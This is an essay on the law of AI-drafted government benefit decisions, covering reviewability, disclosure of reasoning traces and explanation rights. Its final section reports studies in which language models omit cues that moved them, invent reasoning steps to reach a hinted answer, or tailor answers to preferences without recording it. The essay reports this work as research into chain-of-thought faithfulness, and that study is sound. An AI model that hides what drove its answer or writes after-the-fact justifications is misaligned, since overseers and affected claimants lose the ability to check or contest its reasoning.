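Sinclair (2025), in *Struggling to Combat the Code*, lists whether an administrative decision requires human cognition among the new questions about automation. The Federal Court of Australia gave a partial answer in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer entered details into a system that generated a letter from a template, and did not check the letter before it went out. The taxpayer understood the letter to mean that paying about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including the interest. After he paid, the tax office said it had never decided to waive the remaining interest.

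The majority sided with the tax office. It held that a decision required both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act expressing it, and that nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt to technology that increasingly works without human mental processes.

In this case, the requirement let the authority disown its letter, even though it seems meant to protect the public. Similarly, an unemployed person could receive an automated grant and then learn that it was never a decision. Parliament can prevent this by statute, as Australia's Migration Act does by treating certain decisions by computer programs as decisions of the minister. Such a provision establishes whose decision it was, but not whether the program's intermediate text counts as the minister's reasons.

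*Pintarich* probably does not affect an official who skims a draft refusal and signs it, because that official has still reached a conclusion, however lazily. The real complaint is that the official did not consider the claim. An Australian authority therefore gains little by arguing, in support of the second premise, that the model's grounds were its own because the official added nothing. It might then have to admit that nobody considered the claim.

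### The duty to inquire into the system

English law offers a different ground for challenging a decision, which avoids the question of whose reasons count. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a minister ordered a newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for its grammar schools in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not established whether the council could make a reasonable selection without the teachers.

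Huq argues that this duty extends to AI, so that when a system materially influences a decision, the authority should look into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. The more heavily the authority relies on the system, the more it should inquire. *AI in local decision-making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, applies *Tameside* to the data behind such systems and warns that authorities could run into trouble if they cannot explain the source or quality of key inputs.

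A court can intervene over missing information only if that information is so central that the decision is irrational without it. Huq cites *R (Plantagenet Alliance) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2014), which held that a further inquiry may have been sensible without being legally necessary. Craig, who wrote a leading textbook, suggests stricter review where AI endangers fundamental rights. Huq thinks the ordinary test is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system can make information about its reliability central.

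Suppose an English authority bought a tool on Nevada's terms, tested it on old cases and accepted that it got one draft in ten wrong. A court could hardly find that no reasonable authority would have accepted the tool on those results, at least if officials properly checked each draft. An authority that had run no tests would be much more likely to lose. Under Huq's test, challenges to reckless purchases would therefore succeed more often than challenges to mediocre tools.

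In the invented case, the better complaint is that the official could have made a simpler inquiry by opening the file to check the draft's claim that there was no medical evidence from before the resignation. If the official instead relied on the trace to check the draft, then on Huq's approach the authority should also have found out whether the model's traces are accurate.

### A clerk's memo, an official's mind or an instrument reading

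A claimant who wants to use the trace in court must obtain it and then persuade the court to look at it. In American federal cases, both steps may depend on what the judge thinks the trace resembles.

When an official makes the decision, recorded AI reasoning most closely resembles a clerk's draft memo. The deliberative process privilege, which protects frank discussion inside an agency, usually covers such memos. Currey describes the privilege's limits in *Rationalizing the Administrative Record for Equitable Constitutional Claims*. It covers documents that precede a decision and form part of the deliberation, but not purely factual material or the agency's working law. Judges can also weigh the claimant's need for a document against the harm disclosure would do to frank discussion.

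Disclosing a model's reasoning trace does less harm than disclosing a clerk's memo, so the case for withholding it is weaker. A clerk may soften a memo for fear of seeing it in court, but a model has no career to protect. An agency might still respond to disclosure by choosing software that stores no traces, which would be a real loss. Any doubts an official types into a prompt deserve the usual protection.

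The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v Sears, Roebuck & Co* (1975) that the privilege is also lost if the agency expressly adopts the memo in its final decision. An agency that wants to use the trace as its reasons would therefore have to adopt it expressly and let the claimant read it.

A judge might instead compare the trace to the decision-maker's mind, which American law protects more strongly. This protection comes from a long dispute over the fees agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936, the Supreme Court held that the official who decides must personally consider the evidence, although assistants may sift it first. The agents then questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v Morgan* (1941), the Court said this should never have happened, because courts should not probe an official's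 mental processes, just as they should not probe a judge's. Claimants therefore usually cannot ask officials whether they considered the evidence, even though the law requires them to consider it.

The comparison between a model's trace and an official's private thinking fits best when no human takes part, because the model then does any deciding. But in that case there is no official to protect from cross-examination, and reading a stored file doesn't take a senior official away from work. An agency that shielded the trace as its private thinking would also have a weak case for offering the same text as its reasons.

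The better argument for excluding the trace is that it is irrelevant. Currey explains that in ordinary cases the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, treats officials' actual motives as legally immaterial and judges an agency by its stated reasons. That logic also applies to a model's text, whether or not anyone needs protection.

The third comparison is with an instrument reading, such as the result from a breath-alcohol meter. A reading is factual, so the deliberative privilege does not cover it, and it belongs in the record if the official relied on it. The claimant could then ask about testing and error rates. The comparison suits a line in the trace listing the documents the model processed, but not a finding that someone lacked good cause to resign, which is an evaluation. A meter also measures something outside itself, whereas much of a trace purports to describe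 how the model reached its answer, which makes the trace more like a log of the meter's internal workings. The model's recommendation is more like the reading.

A court could apply different comparisons to different parts of the text. It could order disclosure of the parts that record which documents the model used, and treat the evaluation as a draft memo. In the hypothetical case, the statement that no earlier medical evidence exists would count as factual, because anyone can check it against the file.

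### Whether the trace is in the administrative record

Even an unprivileged trace might be outside the administrative record. According to Currey, agencies usually assemble this record only after someone sues, by selecting from a larger set of internal files. A claimant can ask the court to complete it with material that the agency "directly or indirectly considered". An official who opened the trace considered it directly. If the official saw only the draft, the claimant would have to argue that the trace influenced the official indirectly, through the draft. Courts also presume that the agency compiled the record properly, and many require clear evidence to rebut that presumption.

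Federal courts disagree about whether deliberative documents belong in the record. The D.C. Circuit held in *Oceana v Ross* (2019) that they do not unless the claimant shows bad faith or improper behaviour, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, followed in 2023. Courts in the Second and Fourth Circuits have sometimes treated these documents as part of the record but allowed the agency to withhold them as privileged, and a growing number of trial judges elsewhere have done the same. If the agency has to list what it withholds, the claimant at least learns that a reasoning trace exists, which they may never discover under *Oceana*.

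The rules differ again for formal adjudications, which resemble trials. The agency may rely only on the record, which consists of the transcript, the exhibits and the papers filed. A trace that the model generated after the hearing is not part of that record. But if the trace contained a fact from outside the hearing, such as something about the employer from the model's training data, the claimant could object that they had no chance to answer it.

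Judicial review in England has no closed record of this kind. The authority has a duty of candour, and the court can also order disclosure of particular documents needed to resolve the case fairly. An authority would find it hard to withhold a reasoning trace that contradicted an official's account of the decision.

### The bad-faith exception

The American exception for bad faith comes from *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis. The Secretary of Transportation had approved the route without formal findings, and the government defended it with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court sent the case back for review on the full record. It added that judges could require officials to explain their decisions, but that if an agency had made findings at the time, a claimant would first need to make a strong showing of bad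 faith or improper behaviour. The Court later required the same showing in the census case.

This gives an agency that uses a drafting model an odd advantage. A decision explained in a fluent letter is harder to question than a bare refusal with no findings, and a model can write such a letter for every case. Currey notes that the Supreme Court has also since narrowed the remedy. When a record is inadequate, judges should normally send the decision back to the agency for a better explanation rather than investigate the facts themselves.

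The National Law Review's *Going Beyond* reports that the overwhelming majority of courts have declined to use the exception, although the Supreme Court upheld its use in the census case. In *Sokaogon Chippewa Community v Babbitt*, three tribes challenged the government's refusal to approve a casino, which it had attributed to local opposition. They pointed to unexplained delays, suspicious contacts involving lobbyists and White House staff, and a draft staff report that had recommended approval. The judge did not require conclusive proof, and let them add to the record because the evidence raised "suspicions that defy easy explanations".

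A careless signature probably would not count as bad faith. An agency would be in a worse position if it assured the court that its official had reviewed the whole file when its own logs showed that nobody had opened it. But claimants will rarely be able to show this without a leak or a right of access to the trace or the logs.

### When the letter repeats the model's mistake

In the invented case, the letter and the trace both contain the false claim that there was no medical evidence from before the resignation. If the claimant obtains the trace, this shared error may be the best evidence that the official added nothing to the AI's reasoning.

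Matching language alone is limited evidence that an official didn't consider a draft, because the official may have read it, agreed with all of it and seen no reason to rewrite it. In *Anderson v Bessemer City* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt one side's proposed findings word for word, but held that the findings are still the court's own. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), the English Court of Appeal upheld a judgment even though about 94% of its words came from one side's closing submissions.

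A mistake shared by the model's trace and the official's letter is more revealing because a careful reader would probably have corrected it. Suppose the model missed a doctor's note. If officials who read the file would miss it one time in twenty, while those who merely sign always repeat the model's error, the error is twenty times as likely to appear in the letter if the official merely signed. But if someone had scanned the note upside down into the wrong folder, careful officials might miss it half the time, and the error would be only twice as likely. A more unusual mistake, such as a doctor's name that appears in the trace and the letter but nowhere in the file, would be stronger evidence.

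A referee's record across many cases can also help show how well they check drafts. If a tool gets one draft in ten wrong and a referee catches half of those errors, each draft has a 5% chance of being corrected. The chance that this referee would sign 100 drafts in a row unchanged is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A referee who does so is probably catching fewer than half of the errors, unless the tool is more accurate than assumed.

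The claimant in the invented case may not need any of this to win, since the doctor's note already disproves the letter. But proof that the official added nothing would stop the authority from claiming that the official had weighed the note and found it unpersuasive. It would also make the second premise true of this refusal in practice, because all the grounds came from the model. In Nevada, according to experts whom Pasquale quotes, a court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's. That deference is hard to justify if the referee exercised none.

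## What courts and explanation rights have required so far

Claimants in several countries have challenged automated government decisions over the past decade. Most of the systems were formulas, scores or database checks, and none of the judgments discussed here concerned a reasoning trace. But the claimants wanted records that a trace might partly replace. Some asked for the data the system had used about them, some for the rule or formula, and others for an explanation of why they in particular had lost.

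### Data and inputs

In South Africa, the main problem was wrong data. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to working-age adults who have almost no income. The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025) describes how the social security agency vetted applicants by looking for their names in government databases, such as tax and student aid records, and checking their bank accounts. The bank check counted every deposit as income, even money the applicant was holding for somebody else, and the agency refused anyone with more than R624 in a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) adds that a deposit might be a temporary loan. Applicants could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence.

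Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the government conceded that the appeal was too narrow. The judge struck down the regulations that authorised the two checks, relying mainly on the constitutional rights to equality and social assistance. The judge also deleted the word "not" from the rule on appeals so that people could submit new evidence. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million after the government tightened the scheme in 2022. The checks can't explain all of that drop, because the government had also lowered the income limit.

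More transparency would have done little for these applicants, because a record of reasoning only helps a claimant who can bring evidence against it. Suppose the agency had used a language model, and its trace recorded that the claim failed because the applicant had received R900, which was above the limit. Even if this was an accurate account of the model's reasoning, the applicant would still have had no way to prove that the R900 belonged to a cousin.

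The government appealed. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the claimants pointed to a 33% error rate in the database checks and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. The high rejection rate proves little by itself, since most of the refusals may have been right, but it is more worrying when the appeal body cannot look at new evidence. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026 and had not given judgment by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*.

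*K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a case in the US District Court for the District of Idaho, concerned a programme for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities, in which software set each person's annual Medicaid budget for care at home. The disputed inputs came from an interview in which an assessor used a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages to score abilities such as copying a circle or asking for food to be passed. The assessor then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

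The state let participants look at particular questions and answers in the booklet, but not copy them or use the booklet at an appeal hearing. The publisher said that copying would cost it money and let people prepare for the test. The judge weighed these concerns against the importance of the scores and the risk of error, as the constitutional guarantee of due process requires, and found for the participants. They could not prove a mistake in the booklet without being able to use it at the hearing. The state had to plan how participants would see the parts they needed and show them to the hearing officer. The judge suggested that a protective order, which limits what people may do with a document, could address most of the publisher's concerns.

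This reasoning would help a claimant who wanted the factual parts of a trace. In the invented case, the claimant could use the line about missing medical evidence to ask whether the doctor's note ever reached the model. But Idaho calculated the budget directly from the scores by a known method, so an error in them plainly mattered. It is less clear that an error in a trace changed the model's answer.

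### The rule or formula

Teachers in Houston had a different problem, because even their employer did not know how the system calculated their scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned software that compared the progress of a teacher's students in standardised tests with the state average. The software company, SAS, divided each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

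index = value-added score ÷ standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five categories. With a standard error of 2, a score of −4.02 gives an index of −2.01 and the lowest rating, while a score of −3.98 gives an index of −1.99 and the second-lowest. A very small mistake in the score could therefore affect a teacher's job.

SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it to the teachers or the district. The district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. An expert with much better access to the code could not reproduce them either. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because correcting one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

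The judge relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1982), in which two air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests. The laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. The controllers knew the general testing method and could question the laboratory's director, but the appeals court held that they also needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge thought the teachers similarly needed a chance to check their scores.

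The district defended the secrecy by arguing that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its algorithms secret, but said the district could not then use them to dismiss people. If a policy of relying on secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy.

The district also argued that the score was only one factor, which a hearing officer could disregard. The judge did not believe this. The district had set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by the scores. A court could likewise reject an authority's claim that a model's drafts are only advice if the authority sets targets for how often officials accept them.

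The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. The judge allowed the procedural claim to proceed to trial, but the district won on every other claim. The judge rejected the argument that the scores were irrational because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The parties then settled. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

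*Banks* is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to rely on a trace, because a trace is more like the laboratory's account of the test than like the sample. To test the result, claimants would need the same model with the same instructions, settings and file, or an independent expert who had them. Since a model can give different answers on different runs, they would also need enough runs to see how often it refused the claim.

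In Idaho, access to the formula exposed errors that no single participant could have found. The state started with 3,512 participants' records to build its budget tool, but the software could use only 733 of them, about a fifth. Many records were plainly wrong or incomplete, including one that showed a budget of $24 million. State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished human reconsideration, reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The tool was probably wrong less often than that overall, because people who ask for reconsideration are more likely to have a bad budget.

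The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, and ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve and regularly test it. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the claimants' lawyers, the state had still not introduced a fair system when the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

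European courts have also required governments to disclose the rules behind automated decisions. In 2017, the Council of State, the Netherlands' highest general administrative court, ruled on AERIUS, the government software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or other project deposits on protected nature sites. The court was concerned that permits could rest on a black box. It held that ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, because otherwise the people affected could not check the results and would be at an unfair disadvantage in court.

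In two 2019 rulings, Italy's Council of State considered an algorithm that assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers had received posts far from home that did not match their stated preferences, and the ministry could not show them why. The court required authorities to disclose how they had developed the algorithm, what priorities it applied and which data it used. They also had to explain the technical formula in terms of the legal rule it was meant to carry out, so that a judge could check whether it did. In the later ruling, the court held that the supplier's confidentiality did not justify withholding this information, and that a person must be able to check the automated result and overrule it.

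These rulings assume there is a rule to disclose. A language model has billions of numerical weights, and a claimant who received them all would learn nothing about good cause. The closest equivalent to the formula is probably the authority's instructions to the model. If the authority had instructed it to refuse anyone who had not asked their employer for adjustments, the claimant could argue that the law contains no such requirement. The same instruction would affect every similar claim, so disclosing it could help far more people than disclosing one trace. But a model doesn't always follow its instructions, and they leave much to its judgement.

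### An account of the individual decision

The Idaho dispute began several years before the ruling on the tool, when the state sent people notices that it had cut their budgets. The notices included a thorough record of the steps in the calculation. For one participant, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued in this way to a final figure.

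The courts still found the notices inadequate because they did not give the reason the budgets had gone down, so a participant would have had to compare two years' calculations to work out what had changed. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a summary of the appeal, the state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The federal appeals court disagreed and upheld the order that stopped the cuts until the state could write a proper notice.

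The state's internal review had a similar gap. A manager could raise a budget if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but no regulation defined those words, and the state gave no reasons to participants who lost. The judge ordered the state to write a standard, list the documents that would satisfy it and give reasons when it refused. The judge also required that participants have a competent person to help them, since many could not read the notice. A long reasoning trace would also be of little use to those participants.

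A Canadian court gave much less weight to how software had contributed to a decision. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian man was refused a work permit to start a lift and escalator business. He challenged the refusal partly because the immigration department had used Chinook, a program that displays information from many applications together so that officers can process them faster. The department says Chinook contains no AI, although the judge said it had used AI to assemble input for the decision. The Federal Court held that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to decide whether it was reasonable given the record, whether or not AI had played a part.

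This approach follows from the Canadian law on reasons, under which a court reads what the decision-maker wrote. It works reasonably well if the software only organizes the file. But if a model drafts the refusal and an officer signs it without reading it, the court would review the model's text on the assumption that it records the officer's thinking. The claimant would have trouble disproving that assumption without some access to the software's output.

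### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a more direct way to seek an explanation. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits authority would normally need such a law. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

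The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what those words mean in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a bad credit risk. The credit company's only explanation was that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that made her look very creditworthy, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

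An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. CK then had to go back to court to enforce the ruling, and the judge asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert said the company should give CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the company would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

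The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, because its main purpose is to let the person give their point of view and contest the decision. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, since neither is concise or intelligible. Even if its system is complex, a company must find a way to tell people which of their data it used.

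The Court suggested that for a credit score like CK's, it might be enough to say how much the result would have changed with different data. It left the Austrian court to decide whether that was enough.

The company had also relied on trade secrets, and an Austrian statute generally denied access to data if disclosure would reveal one. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. The company must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is less drastic than the Houston solution, which overturns the policy and leaves the secret protected. It also lets a judge check whether the material supports the company's explanation, even if the claimant never sees it. A government authority would have to follow this procedure if its supplier refused to release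 a trace or a set of instructions.

The case also shows how long it can take to enforce the right. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK won her first case, and the ruling clarified her right to an explanation but did not get her a phone contract. Idaho's participants had 28 days to appeal against a decision on their care plan. A claimant with a deadline like that needs the explanation in the decision letter.

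### Whether a trace would be enough

An authority could not meet its duty under *Dun & Bradstreet* just by sending the claimant a raw trace. Traces can run to thousands of words, with repetition and abandoned ideas, and they look rather like the detailed description of every step that the Court rejected. The authority could use the trace to prepare a short explanation, as long as that explanation was true.

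The word "actually" matters because the equal weighting that the company described to CK did not seem to fit the profile that led to her refusal. The Court said that if the two differed, the company had to explain the difference and how it had reached the actual result. If a model refused a claim because of the claimant's postcode but its trace discussed medical evidence, a clear summary of that trace would be a wrong explanation, even if the authority believed it.

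This is the strongest legal support so far for the argument's first premise, that the law requires the true grounds. It gives better support than *Chenery* does for the kind of fidelity Ping wanted from American agencies. But it comes from data protection law, and a breach entitles the claimant to better information without necessarily invalidating the refusal. The Court was also writing about how a system uses personal data, which is not quite the same as an authority's legal grounds.

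The Court's test requires the explanation to show which personal data the system used, but there is some doubt about how accurately it must do so. A language model typically receives a whole file, so one could say that it "used" every document in it. The authority could then comply by listing the documents and briefly describing the model's instructions, without providing a trace. On a stricter reading, the system used only the data that affected the result. This reading fits the Court's purpose better, because a claimant who receives a list of forty documents still does not know which one to argue about. It also requires the authority to find out which data affected the result, and a trace is only one possible source of that information.

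The Court's suggestion about different data may offer an easier way to explain a decision. Suppose the authority in the invented case runs the model 100 times with the doctor's note clearly labelled, and it still refuses 95 times. The missing evidence was therefore not the whole explanation. The authority can use the trace to choose the next fact to change, which is the lack of any request for adjustments. If adding a request cuts the refusals to 10, the authority can tell the claimant, based on these results, that labelling the note would probably not have changed the decision by itself, but that requesting adjustments as well probably would have.

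Such an explanation can mislead if the authority changes only one fact at a time. The medical evidence and the adjustments might each be enough for a refusal, as with the family in Arunkumar V's study who had both too many assets and a house. Changing either one alone would then make no difference, so both might wrongly appear irrelevant.

### Asking for the trace itself

A claimant may want to read the trace even if it isn't an adequate explanation. Article 15 of the GDPR also gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, whether or not an official took part in the decision. A trace about a benefit claim is full of facts about the claimant.

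The nearest precedent is *YS v Minister voor Immigratie* (2014), which the Court of Justice decided under the GDPR's predecessor. Dutch immigration officers wrote internal notes setting out the applicant's details and a legal analysis for the colleagues who would make the final decision. The Court held that the applicant's details were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It did not want the right of access to become a general right to see administrative documents.

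On that basis, a claimant could obtain the sentence about the missing medical evidence but perhaps not a discussion of what "good cause" means. The finding that this claimant lacked good cause falls between the two. Two later cases help the claimant. *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and *Dun & Bradstreet* treated the credit profile the company had generated about CK as data she could ask for. A court that followed these cases would probably release most evaluations of the claimant, while letting the authority remove purely legal passages.

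This right covers only data that the authority or its supplier still holds, so an appellant cannot use it to obtain a trace that nobody stored. It also does not establish whether a stored trace accurately describes the model's reasoning.

### When an official takes part

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to exclude a draft that an official signs. The Court of Justice read it more broadly in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), a case about credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract with someone. Otherwise the lender could say a person had decided, the scoring company could say it had only supplied a number, and nobody would owe an explanation. By the same logic, a model's recommendation might count as an automated decision if officials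 almost always adopt it, though the ruling did not concern an authority's own drafting tool.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is aimed at this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They have this right even if an official was involved in the decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

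The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's main duties for this group of high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it is doubtful whether claimants can use it before then.

A trace would satisfy only part of an Article 86 request. It might show what the model proposed and the stated grounds, but not what the official did with the proposal. That information would have to come from the official or the authority's other records.

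The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 86. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the Article 22C safeguards, which, as Huq explains, do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. British courts may consider *Dun & Bradstreet* when they interpret the right to information in Article 22C, but they do not have to follow it.

The British rule is sensible if the official really reads the file, because a human decision-maker can then give the claimant reasons in the ordinary way. It works much less well for a claimant who can't tell how carefully the official read it. The authority holds the logs and drafts that would show whether the safeguards apply, and the claimant may need the safeguards to get those records.

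A claimant who obtains the trace could point out that it contains the same mistake as the letter, and argue that the decision was in effect automated. The authority could answer that the official had read the file but missed the doctor's note. Article 22C might then not apply, but the authority would be admitting that the official had overlooked the most important document in the file.

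## Whether the trace leaves out what moved the model

In the invented case, the trace lists two grounds, the missing medical evidence and the failure to ask for adjustments. A lawyer who trusted the trace would prepare an answer to each, but the claimant's name or clumsy English might also have counted against the claim. If either did, the argument's third premise, that the trace leaves out nothing that moved the model, is false.

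### What makes a trace faithful

Researchers call a trace faithful if it correctly states what caused the model's answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this down into four conditions:

- Causal relevance: each written step makes a difference. If the model would still refuse after someone reversed the sentence about adjustments, that sentence was irrelevant.
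- Causal dependence: the answer rests on the written reasoning, and the reasoning is not a cover for some other cause.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause of the answer. A trace that omitted a decisive postcode would be incomplete.
- Soundness: the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the legal test for good cause.

Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. This exception matters in an appeal because a claimant hopes to find a trace that faithfully records a legal error.

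The third premise is about completeness. Relevance and dependence concern whether the written steps affect the answer, which researchers test by editing the trace. Barez and colleagues want the trace to identify the causally important factors, which is also the fair way to read this premise. Read literally, it could never be met, because no readable text could list the billions of calculations behind an answer.

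A faithful trace need not be plausible (convincing to a reader) or lead to a correct answer. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who examined its internal states found that it had partly used a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Its answer was correct, and its explanation was plausible but unfaithful. A benefits model might instead misread the date on a doctor's note, record that misreading faithfully, and wrongly refuse the claim.

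### Faithful for what purpose

How much a trace can omit and still count as faithful depends on what people use it for. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that established measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures compare the model's score for its decision on the whole file, s(file), with its score on an altered file:

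sufficiency = s(file) − s(only the named items)

comprehensiveness = s(file) − s(file without the named items)

An explanation does well if its sufficiency value is low and its comprehensiveness value is high. Suppose missing medical evidence and the lack of a request for adjustments would each be enough for a refusal, but the letter names only the first ground. The model would still refuse if given only that ground, so the letter looks faithful on sufficiency. It would also refuse if given everything else, so the letter looks unfaithful on comprehensiveness. Both results are accurate, because the ground in the letter was enough for the refusal but not needed for it.

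Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a disclosure should settle which measure to use. Their example is the adverse-action notice, in which American lenders must state the "principal reasons" for refusing someone credit. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the federal rule on these notices, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The notices are meant to deter discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to help applicants improve their position or correct errors.

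Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, dividing the difference in score among the factors, and naming those with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to a risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally between the two joint factors, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the applicant's credit use was a reporting error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

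Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in cases like Arunkumar V's housing example, where either of two facts was enough for a refusal, so changing only one would not have changed the decision. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which rule to use.

That analysis covers numerical scores for input factors and lists of selected inputs, not traces, but its point about purpose also applies to traces. A claimant preparing a benefit appeal needs the trace to include every fact whose correction might change the result. For a discrimination complaint, the trace also has to include any protected characteristic that counted, even slightly. The same trace might therefore be complete enough for the appeal but not for the complaint.

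### Planting a cue

Researchers can only detect an omission if they know something that moved the model, so they usually plant it themselves. The hint test has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the cued answer.
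4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, changes its answer on 200 of them when the cue is added, and mentions the cue in 50 of those 200 traces. Its admission rate is 50 ÷ 200, or 25%. The rate excludes the other 800 questions because there is no sign that the cue changed those answers.

Barez and colleagues describe an early test of this, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed arguments for whichever answer the models had picked.

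Later models, trained to reason at length, did better but still often omitted the cue. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Another 2025 study, by Chua and Evans and cited by Barez and colleagues, found rates of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training. The difference between the two results for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the rate depends heavily on the cues and on how researchers count mentions, so an authority could not take a model's published rate and apply it to benefit claims.

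Sometimes a model invents steps as well as omitting the cue. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that reached 4 through an intermediate value of 0.8. An analysis of its internal states showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it led to 4. A model that wrote a refusal this way would resemble an official who picks the outcome and then looks for grounds.

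### Cues buried in the file

Most of these tests put the cue in the user's message, but an authority's model would more often receive a claim file through a software tool that fetches documents. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 5,000 prompts to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each prompt contained a cue about somebody's preferences, such as political leanings. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue arrived either in the user's message or through a tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history.

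Gema and colleagues applied a stricter standard than most earlier researchers. They counted a trace only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, because a model can mention a preference once and then argue for it as if on the merits. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in a user message, with gaps ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

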